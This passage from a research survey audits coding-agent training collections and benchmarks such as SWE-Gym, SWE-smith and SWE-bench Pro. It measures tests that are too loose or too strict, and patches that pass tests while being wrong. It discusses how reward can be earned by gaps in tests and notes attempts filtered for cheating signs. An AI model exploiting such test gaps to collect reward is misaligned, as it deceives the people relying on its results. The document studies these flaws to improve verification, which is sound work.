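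SWE-rebench V2 also has the most over-restrictive tests. Liu and colleagues note that its tasks usually have several fail-to-pass tests, each of which can require something the task doesn't state. They do not mention giving the judge the list of names and signatures that the collection supplies to agents. If the judge didn't have the list, it may have faulted some tasks that are fair to agents.

R2E-Gym has the lowest over-restrictive rate, even though its scoring rule is the strictest. An attempt earns reward only if every test gives exactly the recorded result, so an attempt would score 0 if it passed a test that the reference patch failed.

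### Who wrote the Scale-SWE tests

Scale-SWE has the highest share of loose tests, but it is unclear whether the models that helped build it are to blame, because *Arctic-SWE* gives two different accounts of where Scale-SWE's tests came from. One passage attributes the weak tests to the use of "a single human-written PR test" (PR stands for pull request). Another describes an agent that generates the whole test suite.

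Both accounts are partly right, because Scale-SWE's tests, like R2E-Gym's, are a mixture of developer-written and model-written tests. The main text of Zhao and colleagues' paper describes only the agent, which makes the tests sound entirely model-written. But an appendix on the data format lists two fields for fail-to-pass tests, one for the developers' own tests, if there are any, and one for the agent's tests for tasks without them. In the released data, each field is empty for some tasks.

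Neither paper reports how many tasks have tests of each kind, or separate defect rates for them, so the 35.5% cannot be attributed to model authorship. Developers may have written many of the weakest suites, though the evidence is slight. The instructions to the agent ask for 2 to 10 tests per task, so a task with only one test probably uses a developer's. Half of the Scale-SWE tasks have one or two fail-to-pass tests. Human tests are often loose too, at 21.8% in SWE-rebench V2, where developers wrote them all. As Liu and colleagues note, developers usually write such a test when they already have the fix, to stop the bug from coming back. They have little reason to anticipate every wrong fix someone else might try.

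The model-written problem statements may explain some of Scale-SWE's over-restrictive tests. The agent that writes them must describe any new interface the tests need, but must not mention internal function names unless the pull request's description does. It cannot follow both instructions if a developer's test calls a new internal function that the description doesn't name. When the description is empty or vague, the instructions tell the agent to "hallucinate the likely error message or wrong output" from the code change. This guess could describe a symptom that the old code never produced.

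In Zhao and colleagues' own audit, four senior PhD students examined 100 random tasks and judged that 94 had a correct environment, tests and problem statement. That is a defect rate of 6%, with an interval of 3–12%, while Liu and colleagues' judge rejected 60% of the Scale-SWE tasks it examined. Loose tests, which readers seldom notice, account for much of the gap. But even without the loose tests, the judge rejected 24%, mostly for over-restrictive tests, which a careful reader could have noticed. Either the students missed many of these or the judge was much stricter.

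### How far to trust the verdicts

Sampling error is negligible because the judge examined every task that passed the re-run. The uncertainty comes from the judge, a single model whose verdicts Liu and colleagues do not compare with human labels. The records of which patches it tried and how they scored also come from the judge, and nobody independently re-ran those patches.

Liu and colleagues argue that the scores make the verdicts more reliable, because the judge has to report a program's result instead of only reasoning about code. This is true of the scores, but a score of 1 shows only that a patch passed the tests, and the judge must still decide whether the patch was wrong. The Amaranth verdict depends entirely on that decision. Over-restrictive verdicts have the same weakness, because a patch the judge considers correct may have scored 0 for breaking something else.

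Liu and colleagues later asked the same model to strengthen the tests of all 5,351 tasks it had judged "too loose", and let it decline if it considered the tests adequate. It declined for 281 of them (5.3%), which gives some idea of how consistent its judgments are. The share was 11.9% for R2E-Gym, 4.2% for SWE-rebench V2 and 3.6% for Scale-SWE. Counting these tasks as adequate would lower the overall rate of loose tests from 30.0% to 28.4%, and R2E-Gym's from 28.1% to 24.7%. These figures probably understate the judge's mistakes, since the same model is likely to repeat its own misreadings.

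The model strengthened the tests of 4,909 tasks, and some of its changes expose plain errors in the originals. One test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently meant to check that a list has one item. In Python, the second argument of `assertTrue` is only the message shown on failure, so the line accepts any list that isn't empty. Liu and colleagues also found that a model trained with the strengthened tests did better than one trained on the same tasks with the original tests. This suggests that the verdict usually identifies a real weakness, although it cannot confirm individual verdicts.

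A task counts as too loose if even one wrong patch passes. Both tasks therefore count as too loose, although the Pillow test accepts almost any patch that stops the crash and the import tests accept a much narrower mistake. The share of wrong attempts that the tests would accept could therefore be far lower or higher than 30.0%.

Unlike an agent in training, the judge had read the reference patch and knew which assertions mattered. It was supposed to write its wrong patches from the issue alone, as a competent programmer might, but it could not exclude what it had already seen, so some of its patches may exploit gaps that few agents would find. In one case, there is evidence that the gap was easy to find. The task was to make doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation, process whole folders. The judge's patch handled only two common file types and ignored the user's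 settings, yet it received full reward. The model that later strengthened the tests came up with the same shortcut without seeing the judge's patch, although it too had read the reference patch.

Failing to find a wrong patch that passes the tests does not prove that none exists. A more capable judge, or the same one with more time, would probably flag more tasks. Any finite set of tests accepts some wrong program, so the measured defect rate depends on how thoroughly the judge searches and which mistakes it considers plausible.

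These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and neither has been measured. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the tasks with adequate tests and caught every task with loose tests, the true rate of loose tests would be about 22%. If it wrongly flagged no tasks but missed a quarter of those with loose tests, the true rate would be 40%.

### Did earlier filters look in only one direction?

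Liu and colleagues argue that earlier quality filters for software tasks looked only for tests that are too strict. A reader can find these by comparing the tests with the issue, for example when a test requires a name the issue never gives. Tests loose enough to accept a wrong patch are harder to notice, because the patch doesn't exist until someone writes it. On this view, even careful filters miss such tests if they only read the task.

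The published descriptions mostly support this for the three audited collections. In SWE-rebench V2, three model judges filter tasks by considering only the issue. A separate step labels seven kinds of mismatch with diagnostic codes B1 to B7, which inform users but remove no tasks. *Arctic-SWE* confuses the two steps, describing the filter as several model judges checking the tests for the seven mismatches. None of the B codes covers tests that accept a wrong patch, so a task with a clear issue and loose tests would get an A. Apart from the admission check and the repeated runs, nothing in this pipeline rejects a task because of its tests.

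The first version of the dataset, described in *SWE-rebench* (2025), has a more ambiguous label, also provided only as metadata. It indicates whether the tests "accurately verify the intended fix" without relying too much on implementation details. The quoted words, read literally, cover loose tests. But the model that assigns the label learned from human ratings of SWE-bench tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that those raters considered whether the tests would unfairly reject a correct solution. If so, the label probably has the same emphasis.

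Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that all of Scale-SWE's quality measures work in the same direction, against tests that demand too much. The agent that writes tests must call a project's public functions instead of newly added internal ones, which does guard against such tests. But its instructions also tell it to vary the inputs and assertions and to write more tests for larger changes. These modest precautions against loose tests do not apply to tasks that use developers' tests, and they do not involve trying a wrong patch.

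Liu and colleagues acknowledge R2E-Gym as an exception. Jain and colleagues ran generated tests on both correct and incorrect patches and found that typically fewer than 20% of the tests could tell them apart. The other 80% are not necessarily faulty, since a test of something that already worked will pass almost any patch. They also counted *toxic* tests, which favour wrong patches over correct ones:

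Toxic(t) = 1 if max Pass(p, t) over incorrect patches p > max Pass(p, t) over correct patches p, and 0 otherwise

A test is toxic when at least one incorrect patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests for some problems. Jain and colleagues measured this on tests that a model wrote to choose among candidate patches for a new problem, not on the tests that decide rewards in R2E-Gym's own training tasks.

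The argument does not hold for all earlier work, because some of it does look for tests that accept too much, though by inspection. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), an earlier automatic labeller, SPICE, uses an agent that explores the project to assess test coverage separately from task clarity. The judge that selected T1's terminal tasks also rejected verifiers that were too weak.

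Inspection can also find some loose tests. The Pillow test visibly checks nothing, and Liu and colleagues' recorder had already found no assertions in it before the judge wrote a patch. The flaw in the import tests is harder to spot because the reader has to think of a name like foo.bar. Running a patch is most useful in such cases because it shows whether a suspected gap in the tests is real.

In Longtail-SWE, Dobrovolskii and colleagues have since added a stage to the SWE-rebench V2 pipeline that uses solution attempts to find and repair defects. The solver starts with only the problem statement and the project, not the reference patch or the hidden tests, so its mistakes are closer to those an agent would make in training. The system discards any changes the solver made to the test files, then runs its patch in a fresh container.

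## The same questions asked of tasks taken from human developers

SWE-rebench V2 lost the largest share of its tasks among the three collections that Liu and colleagues audited, even though people wrote its issues, patches and tests. Model authorship therefore cannot explain every defect. The other possible cause is the admission check, which collections also apply to human-written tasks.

Datasets whose tasks come entirely from human developers provide a comparison group. They show how often tasks are defective when no model helped to write them, but their defect rates are not estimates for synthetic tasks.

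In SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues collected 2,438 tasks from human developers' work, nearly a third of them from pandas, a library for tabular data. A script paired each issue with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request's tests serve as the verifier, with an average of ten fail-to-pass tests per task. The developers wrote the issues and tests while collaborating on software, and had no reason to make the two fit together as a self-contained task.

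### When the pull request and the issue disagree

Pairing an issue with a pull request works only if the pull request does everything the issue asks and nothing more. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two annotators independently check this for every SWE-Gym task. The annotators agreed closely on which tasks were misaligned (kappa 0.91), and a third person settled their disagreements. They found 1,080 misaligned tasks, or 44.3% of the total.

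Wang and colleagues also labelled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that had passed an earlier human review. A task can have more than one label.

| Pattern | Meaning | SWE-Gym | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | The pull request does more than the issue asks | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Unspecified literal | The tests require exact text or values that the issue does not give | 15.9% | 0.2% |
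| Incomplete specification | Details appear or change only in later discussion | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Defective pull request | The patch needed a later correction | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Follow-up pull request | The patch completes an earlier fix | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Any misalignment | | 44.3% | 13.6% |

Human screening seems to remove faults that are visible in the task itself, such as a test that checks for exact wording. It removes few defective pull requests, whose defects appear only later in a project's history. But the two sets come from different projects, so screening may not explain the whole difference.

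Some misaligned tasks still give correct rewards. A follow-up pull request makes a task easier than it looks, but the tests can still grade it fairly. Scope creep is a problem only if the tests check the extra work. The labels also apply to whole tasks, so they do not show which test is at fault.

### Checking each assertion against an executed fix

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-Gym one assertion at a time. They dropped duplicates and unusable tasks, leaving 2,265. They then removed about 260 more, including tasks whose reference patch failed, tasks with unstable tests, and pull requests that the *PAIChecker* annotators had labelled defective. This screening left 2,001 tasks and went considerably beyond an admission check.

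Two models from different families, Claude Opus 5.5 (run in Claude Code) and GPT-6.1 Sol (run in Codex), judged every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. They saw the issue, the tests, the reference patch and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task. A model flagged an assertion if passing it required information that neither the issue nor the repository provides. Details that a programmer could infer from the project's conventions did not count as missing information.

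For each flagged assertion, each family's agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. A task failed the audit only if a flagged assertion failed on such a fix and the family that wrote the fix considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. When both families had clearly flagged a task, each judged only its own fix. In 374 other tasks, mostly ones where the families disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's fix and the two debated once. This cleared 171 of the 374 tasks.

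Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had an assertion that rejected a reasonable fix. Both families upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one family upheld the other 128. Counting only the 963 lowers the rate to 48%.

About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that the issue does not require. In a task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, the issue requires paged results from one function, but a test also requires them from a second function that is not in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of the verdicts, and a verdict can have several causes. In a pandas task, the issue requires a warning about an outdated way of passing data but does not specify the wording, and the test passes only with the sentence that the project's developers wrote.

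The contested verdicts include real disputes about what an issue means. In a task from MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, the issue reports that a conversion function adds a dimension to an array that has none. It attributes the fault to a particular library call and uses the number 2 as an example. The test also tries a plain integer. One family judged that the issue covers only arrays, while the other judged that a fix must also handle integers to address the stated cause.

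### Repairing the issue instead of the tests

Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and changed the tests in only one case. They tried this on 588 tasks and accepted 184 of the repairs. To be accepted, a repair had to contain no file paths or private names, two model judges had to agree that it did not leak the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again. Another 471 tasks could not be repaired this way, many of them because a test used a private function or an internal module.

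The released set, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, including the 184 with repaired issues. The release marks 53 of them because the issue contains the full solution or the tests seem unrelated to the issue.

The repairs also provide evidence about the verdicts. In another Moto task, the issue specifies an error for removing a permission that does not exist, but the test also requires a specific error message that the issue does not give. Qwen3.5-9B, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure difficulty, solved the original task in none of eight attempts, and in seven of eight once the issue contained the message. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average gain was 2.1 passes out of eight, while the average did not change on 92 unrepaired tasks that they measured again.

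Part of this gain would appear even if the original tasks had been fair, because an added requirement is also a hint. One repair, in the data-versioning tool DVC, names the function that the test calls, which tells the agent where to make the fix.

### Why unsolved tasks are so often defective

Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with each task's pass count, the number of Qwen3.5-9B's eight attempts that passed the tests. In a sample of 512 original tasks, the model never solved 77, and 57 of these (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Of the 435 it solved at least once, 85 (20%) had such a test. These counts leave out the tasks that they repaired. The contrast holds under several other definitions.

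| Tasks and definition of a flaw | Flawed, never solved | Flawed, sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 512, main definition | 74.0% | 19.5% |
| Including tasks with a successful repair | 83.1% | 28.0% |
| Only verdicts that both families upheld | 67.5% | 12.9% |
| Only tasks with one fail-to-pass test | 61.5% | 12.3% |
| All 1,413 tasks in the pool behind the sample | 71.3% | 18.2% |
| Human labels from *PAIChecker*, 1,252 tasks in the pool | 61.0% | 20.6% |

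When a test requires wording that is not in the issue, all eight attempts will usually fail. Difficulty could also explain some of the pattern, since large changes are harder to make and tend to have more tests, any of which might be unfair. But the contrast is just as clear among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test.

A pass count of zero is weaker evidence about any one task, because a model that solves a sound task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks in the pool 16 more attempts with a larger budget. 79% of the tasks that stayed unsolved were flawed, compared with 34% of those the model solved at least once.

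The link also means the overall defect rate depends on the share of hard tasks in a sample. Never-solved tasks make up 15% of the 512-task sample but 54% of the pool. The flawed share is 28% in the sample and about 47% in the pool, as estimated from the pool's rates for the two groups.

Other auditors found the same link with other models. *The Verification Horizon* reports it for SWE-rebench tasks. SWE-bench Verified had 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the public leaderboard had solved, and Wang and colleagues labelled 14 of them (41.2%) misaligned. The rate was 5.7% for tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

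OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforce one particular implementation, and in 18.8% the tests check functions that the issue does not describe. Three engineers had already reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. The new review left out the benchmark's other 362 tasks. If those were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%, close to Wang and colleagues' 13.6%.

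A success does not prove that a task is fair, either, because a model that has seen a project's later history can pass a test that would be unfair to anyone else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model referred to release notes for the web framework Django and correctly identified the version that introduced the parameter.

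### Wrong patches that passed

To measure false positives, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed the tests of 512 tasks from the audited set. Both families labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the reference patch. A patch counted as a false positive only if both called it incorrect and a script confirmed the fault. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference patch, but a different output on the Qwen patch.

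This rule identified 484 false positives, or 26.1% of the passing patches. In one pandas task, five of the six passing patches were false positives. One of them passed every original test but ignored the `into` argument.

Another 37.3% of the patches were undetermined, meaning they were not confirmed false positives but at least one family did not judge them correct. These include 172 that both families judged incorrect without a script to prove it. The rule can only find patches that break something that used to work, so it misses a patch that fixes half of the reported problem and damages nothing else.

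If every undetermined patch were wrong, the false-positive share would be 63%. The two model families' own labels also differed widely, with Claude marking 705 patches (38%) as incorrect and GPT marking 1,088 (59%), for a kappa of 0.50.

Unlike the overly strict tests, false positives occurred at every level of difficulty, making up 19–36% of passing patches depending on the pass count. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 (52%) had at least one false positive. That is twice the percentage of passing patches that were false positives.

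### How well the SWE-Gym verdicts hold up

Two members of Zhang and colleagues' team labelled 105 items without AI help and without seeing the verdicts. When an item was an assertion, they decided whether the issue or the repository settles what it checks.

| Items | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 flagged assertions | both people found 33 unsettled |
| 30 assertions from tasks that passed the audit | one person found 3 unsettled, the other 1 |
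| 15 patches counted as false positives | one person found 10 incorrect, the other 12 |
| 15 patches that the audit labelled correct | each person found 1 incorrect |

The second row is a demanding test because it covers the assertions that failed most often in the model's unsuccessful attempts. The people therefore rarely faulted an assertion just for being hard to pass.

In the first row, people upheld 73% of the 45 assertions, with a 95% interval of 59–84%. If the same share of all verdicts were correct, the defect rate would fall from 55% to about 40%. That is probably too large a cut, because 37 of the 45 assertions came from sometimes-solved tasks, while never-solved tasks account for about four-fifths of the flawed tasks in the pool. People upheld 25 of those 37 assertions and all eight from never-solved tasks. Weighting the two groups by their share of the flawed tasks gives a defect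 rate of about 51%, although eight checks are too few to rule out a 30% error rate in the verdicts on never-solved tasks.

The audit seems to have missed few tasks that its own method could find. Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 79 tasks that the audit had cleared and re-checked them with the full procedure of alternative fixes and debate. Two were judged faulty, though one of those verdicts was contested. At that rate, about 23 of the 910 cleared tasks would be faulty, which would add roughly one percentage point to the defect rate. However, the re-check used the same models, so it would not reveal faults that they all miss.

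The two families agreed well on which tasks had a flagged assertion, with a kappa of 0.80. The alternative fixes were good enough for their failures to be informative, since 98.3% broke none of the tests that already passed, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that had no flagged assertion. Models trained on the audited tasks did somewhat better than models trained on the originals, which is another sign that the flagged faults were real.

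*PAIChecker*'s human labels are a more independent check. Zhang and colleagues used the three patterns in which the tests or the patch go beyond the issue: scope creep, unspecified literals and incomplete specification. Of the 726 tasks with one of these labels, 82% failed the audit, compared with 37% of the 1,149 tasks without one. These percentages imply that the audit and the annotators agreed on about 70% of tasks, for a kappa of about 0.4.

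Differences in definition explain part of the gap. The "unspecified literal" label covers fixed values such as error messages, not a test that calls a function the issue never names. Unspecified interfaces and arbitrary design choices are common in the audit, but none of the three labels describes them well. Agreement was weakest on tasks the model sometimes solved, where the audit failed 46% of labeled tasks and 25% of the rest.

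### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a second human-written case. Its 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People added a list of requirements and interfaces to each issue, which ought to prevent many hidden demands of the kind found in SWE-Gym.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents investigated each task in its environment and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Both reviews found overly strict tests, underspecified or misleading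 instructions, and tests that check too little.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI describes no review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so any defects among them are missing from both totals.

The benchmark's maintainers published their own audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), in October. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66%. The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs mainly changed grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. Without those repairs, the total is 252 tasks, or 34.5%. The largest group of these is 141 tasks (19% of all 731) whose tests required something that the instructions left out,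 even with the added requirements.

When a flag from either of two agent-run audits led to a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Each of the 642 remaining tasks has since been solved by at least one leading model, so none is impossible, but the tests may still be too lenient.

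Dan and colleagues listed insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34 tasks (4.7%). Both Pro audits relied heavily on reading the tasks and studying failed attempts, whereas a weak test shows up when a wrong attempt passes. Liu and colleagues' judge, which deliberately wrote wrong patches, found loose tests in 21.8% of SWE-rebench V2. Pro's tests may be better, but the search method could account for much of the difference.

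### Separating authorship from screening

| Human-written tasks | Auditor | Counted as defective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Wang and colleagues | any mismatch between issue and pull request | 1,080 of 2,438 (44.3%) |
| SWE-Gym | Zhang and colleagues | a test rejects a reasonable fix | 1,091 of 2,001 (54.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues | any mismatch between issue and pull request | 68 of 500 (13.6%) |
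| SWE-bench Verified, hard tasks only | OpenAI | serious fault in tests or issue | 82 of 138 (59.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, agents and a researcher | broken task | 200 of 731 (27.4%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, engineers | broken task | 249 of 731 (34.1%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | repaired or discarded, without the grading-file group | 252 of 731 (34.5%) |

Hidden requirements and weak tests are common in software tasks that no model helped to write. These defects arise when a script joins an issue to tests that someone wrote later for another purpose. The admission check does not create them, but it cannot detect them. Wang and colleagues found a lower rate in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that human screening in addition to the admission check removes many of them.

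The table cannot show whether model authorship adds or removes defects, because the auditors used different definitions, and that alone could explain a ten-point gap between two rows. Liu and colleagues applied the same judge to three collections with different authors. They found over-restrictive tests most often where developers had written the issues, but the collections also differ in their projects and in who wrote the tests.

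These audits also cover only software, where the reference solution is code that a project accepted. The *PAIChecker* annotators labelled 6.2% of SWE-Gym's pull requests as defective. By contrast, Shi and Jin's verifier rejected nearly half of the model-written contest solutions it checked in NuminaMath. Model authorship probably does the most harm in tasks like these, where the answer key comes only from the model.

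Running the same audit on matched tasks from the issue-based and pull-request parts of SWE-rebench V2 would give a cleaner comparison, because the tasks would differ only in who wrote their problem statements.

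## Re-checking the solutions that tests rewarded

Most of the audits so far count defective tasks. Makers of software collections often also release attempts that passed the tests, so that other models can learn by imitating them. Auditors can re-check these attempts and count the wrong ones, which measures the errors that entered the training data rather than defects that could introduce them.

The two rates can be far apart. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have loose tests, and the verifier accepts five attempts on every task. If one of the five is wrong on each task with loose tests, and none is wrong elsewhere, then 30 of the 500 accepted attempts are wrong. The collection has a defect rate of 30% per task and 6% per rewarded attempt. In general, if the verifier accepts wᵢ wrong attempts and cᵢ correct ones on task i, then:

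wrong share = Σ wᵢ / Σ (wᵢ + cᵢ)

A task that no attempt passes adds nothing to either sum, so this rate doesn't measure how often tasks are unsolvable or tests reject everything. Tasks with many accepted attempts affect the rate most.

The two rates tend to move together. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which a small model learned from the original tests. A quick check of each problem's tests before training predicted fairly well how much wrong code those tests would reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

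### Running an attempt beside the reference

To build training data from SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues collected 17,906 attempts on 8,686 of its tasks, and 36% of the attempts passed. They kept at most three per task, which left 5,016 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, re-checked these attempts in five steps:

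1. Extract the patch from the record of the attempt. Where a record ended before the model submitted a patch, a later pass rebuilt the patch by replaying the recorded edits.
2. Compare the changed lines with the reference patch. An exact copy needs no further check.
3. Have a model write a *probe*, a short script that calls the changed code on several inputs. The model marks which inputs the issue describes.
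4. Run the probe on the reference solution and on the attempt, and compare the outputs.
5. Have models review the differences and decide whether the attempt is a wrong fix.

In an invented example, an issue says that a function for splitting names leaves a space at the end of the surname. The probe runs the attempt and the reference on "Ada Lovelace " with a trailing space, as described in the issue, and on an empty string, which the issue doesn't mention. If the two differ only on the empty string, the issue gives no reason to prefer either one. If the attempt still leaves the space, it is wrong even if it passed the tests.

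### From different behaviour to wrong fixes

The first pass over SWE-smith produced 873 cases in which the comparison gave a usable result. In 60.7% of them, the attempt behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. In 19.4%, it differed on a case that the issue describes. The reviewing models judged 60 attempts (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Other reviews of the same cases gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5%, a spread slightly wider than the sampling error.

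The drop from 60.7% to 6.9% shows that a difference in behavior from the reference solution is, by itself, weak evidence that a patch is wrong. A model that repairs a function often rewrites part of it, and few issues specify what the function should do with every unusual input. People also have trouble judging these cases. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Generated tests found that 260 of them (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51. If the 77 were representative, between 8% and 28% of all the passing patches would be wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were wrong.

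The MBPP experiment had a similar problem with stricter tests. Its auditors used rules set by people to check every rewarded attempt that had been counted as a false positive, and could confirm that the code was wrong in only 47.6% of them (interval 36–61%).

Rajan later checked the rest of the SWE-smith attempts, using probes from a smaller model and a stricter review, and confirmed another 264 wrong fixes. This brought the total to 324, or 6.5% of the 5,016 attempts. The second pass covered at most 4,143 attempts, so the rate of confirmed wrong fixes was at least 6.4%, close to the rate in the first pass.

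These figures also give a rough estimate of how often wrong attempts pass SWE-smith's tests. If 36% of attempts passed, 6.9% of those were wrong, and no correct attempts failed, then about 2.5% of all attempts were wrong but passed, and 64% were wrong and failed. About 4% of wrong attempts would then have passed. The rate for finished wrong patches is likely to be higher, because some of the failed attempts probably ran out of steps or budget before producing a finished patch.

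### R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces

Jain and colleagues trained their R2E-Gym models on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering 2,048 tasks. Rajan's audit reached a verdict on 485 of these attempts. Of those 485, 16.7% differed from the reference solution on a case described in the issue, and the reviewers judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. In both collections, the reviewers judged about a third of the differences on described cases to be errors.

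Rajan also checked NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes its first release, which contains 207,489 attempts on tasks from SWE-rebench V2. Of these, 65,244 (31%) passed the tests, although the paper gives the pass rate as about 40.6%. Ahmad and colleagues had already discarded unfinished attempts and some that showed signs of cheating.

The audit used version 2.0, from October 2026. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded Python attempts from 229 repositories, taking one per task and sampling each repository in proportion to its share of the rewarded attempts. Of the 384 decided cases, nine (2.3%) were wrong fixes. Seven were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests check only unrelated work in the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

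| Collection | Decided attempts | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, first pass | 873 | 6.9% | 5.4–8.7% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% | 3.7–7.7% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% | 1.2–4.4% |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between SWE-smith and Open-SWE-Traces, but the audits also differed in thoroughness. Each Open-SWE-Traces attempt got only two quick probes, and the whole audit cost $2.51, less than a cent per attempt. Rajan did not review the 164 attempts that differed from the reference only outside the issue, or eight others that only one of two screening models labeled wrong. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%.

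All three rates are far below the shares of tasks with loose tests in Liu and colleagues' audit, which were 28.1% for R2E-Gym and 21.8% for SWE-rebench V2. The results are consistent because the audit used a judge to write wrong patches and counted a task's tests as loose if even one passed, while the models behind these attempts were asked to fix the bug and usually did.

The rate is higher in SWE-Gym, where Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 26.1% of distinct passing patches were wrong, but a weaker model wrote those patches. The two audits also looked for largely different faults. Zhang and colleagues' rule missed incomplete fixes. Rajan concentrated on the cases in the issue, which can reveal incomplete fixes, but would miss much of the damage elsewhere. An audit that counted both kinds of fault would probably find more errors in all of these collections.

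### When the attempt is right and the reference is not

In 15 cases, the attempt followed the issue better than the reference did. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym both use model-written issues. For SWE-smith, a model wrote each issue from the injected bug, one failing test and the output of the test run. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the behaviour described as correct in the issue matches that of the original code.

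Suppose an issue says that a search function should return an empty list when it finds nothing, but the reference function returns `None`, and no test covers the case. An attempt that returns an empty list does what the issue asks and passes the tests. But because it differs from the reference function on a case the issue describes, an auditor who treated the reference as correct would count the attempt as a false positive.

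The problem statement and the reference solution disagree here. The admission check cannot detect this defect, which does no harm in training as long as the tests don't check the disputed behaviour. Someone trying to repair the task could make it worse by adding a test for an empty search and taking the expected result from the reference solution. The task would then reject attempts that follow the problem statement.

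### How firm the rates are

No person labelled any of the attempts from the three collections. Claude models wrote the probes, marked which inputs the issue describes, and reviewed the differences. Claude models also made the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym attempts, so a reviewer may misread an issue the same way as the model that made the attempt, and approve the resulting error. A second model family, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' audit, could have exposed some of these cases.

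Rajan did not choose the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym repositories at random, so the intervals in the table cover only the chance variation from sampling attempts like those checked. The Open-SWE-Traces sample is more representative, at least of that collection's Python attempts.

The rates may be too low because a probe tests only a handful of inputs and can easily miss the one that exposes an error, or too high because the reviews are overly harsh. The closest human evidence is from SWE-Gym, where one person agreed with 10 of 15 false-positive verdicts and another agreed with 12. If people agreed with Rajan's verdicts at similar rates, the SWE-smith rate would fall from 6.9% to about 5%, without accounting for missed errors.

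### One benchmark, rates from 0.9% to 64%

The choice of what to count as wrong can matter far more than any of this. Engineers wrote the tasks and tests in the DeepSWE benchmark from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests. Two groups have re-checked attempts that passed those tests.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent read each passing attempt and write tests for requirements the attempt might violate. The agent kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent compared the test with the instruction alone and rejected it if it demanded anything the instruction did not. An attempt that failed a surviving test counted as wrong. To reduce the agent's work, another version had it examine only a few attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. For comparison, they ran SWE-ABS, an earlier method that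 strengthens the tests before any attempts are examined.

Rajan compared 1,344 passing attempts by five leading models with the reference. Two models screened the differences, and a stricter model review followed.

| Method | Passing attempts | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan: differs on a stated requirement | 1,344 | 40.3% |
| Rajan: both screening models call it wrong | 1,344 | 3.5% |
| Rajan: confirmed by the strict review | 1,344 | 0.9% |
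| SWE-ABS, run by Yao and colleagues | 2,848 | 8.6% |
| Yao and colleagues: each attempt examined | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| Yao and colleagues: tests shared between attempts | 2,848 | 64.0% |

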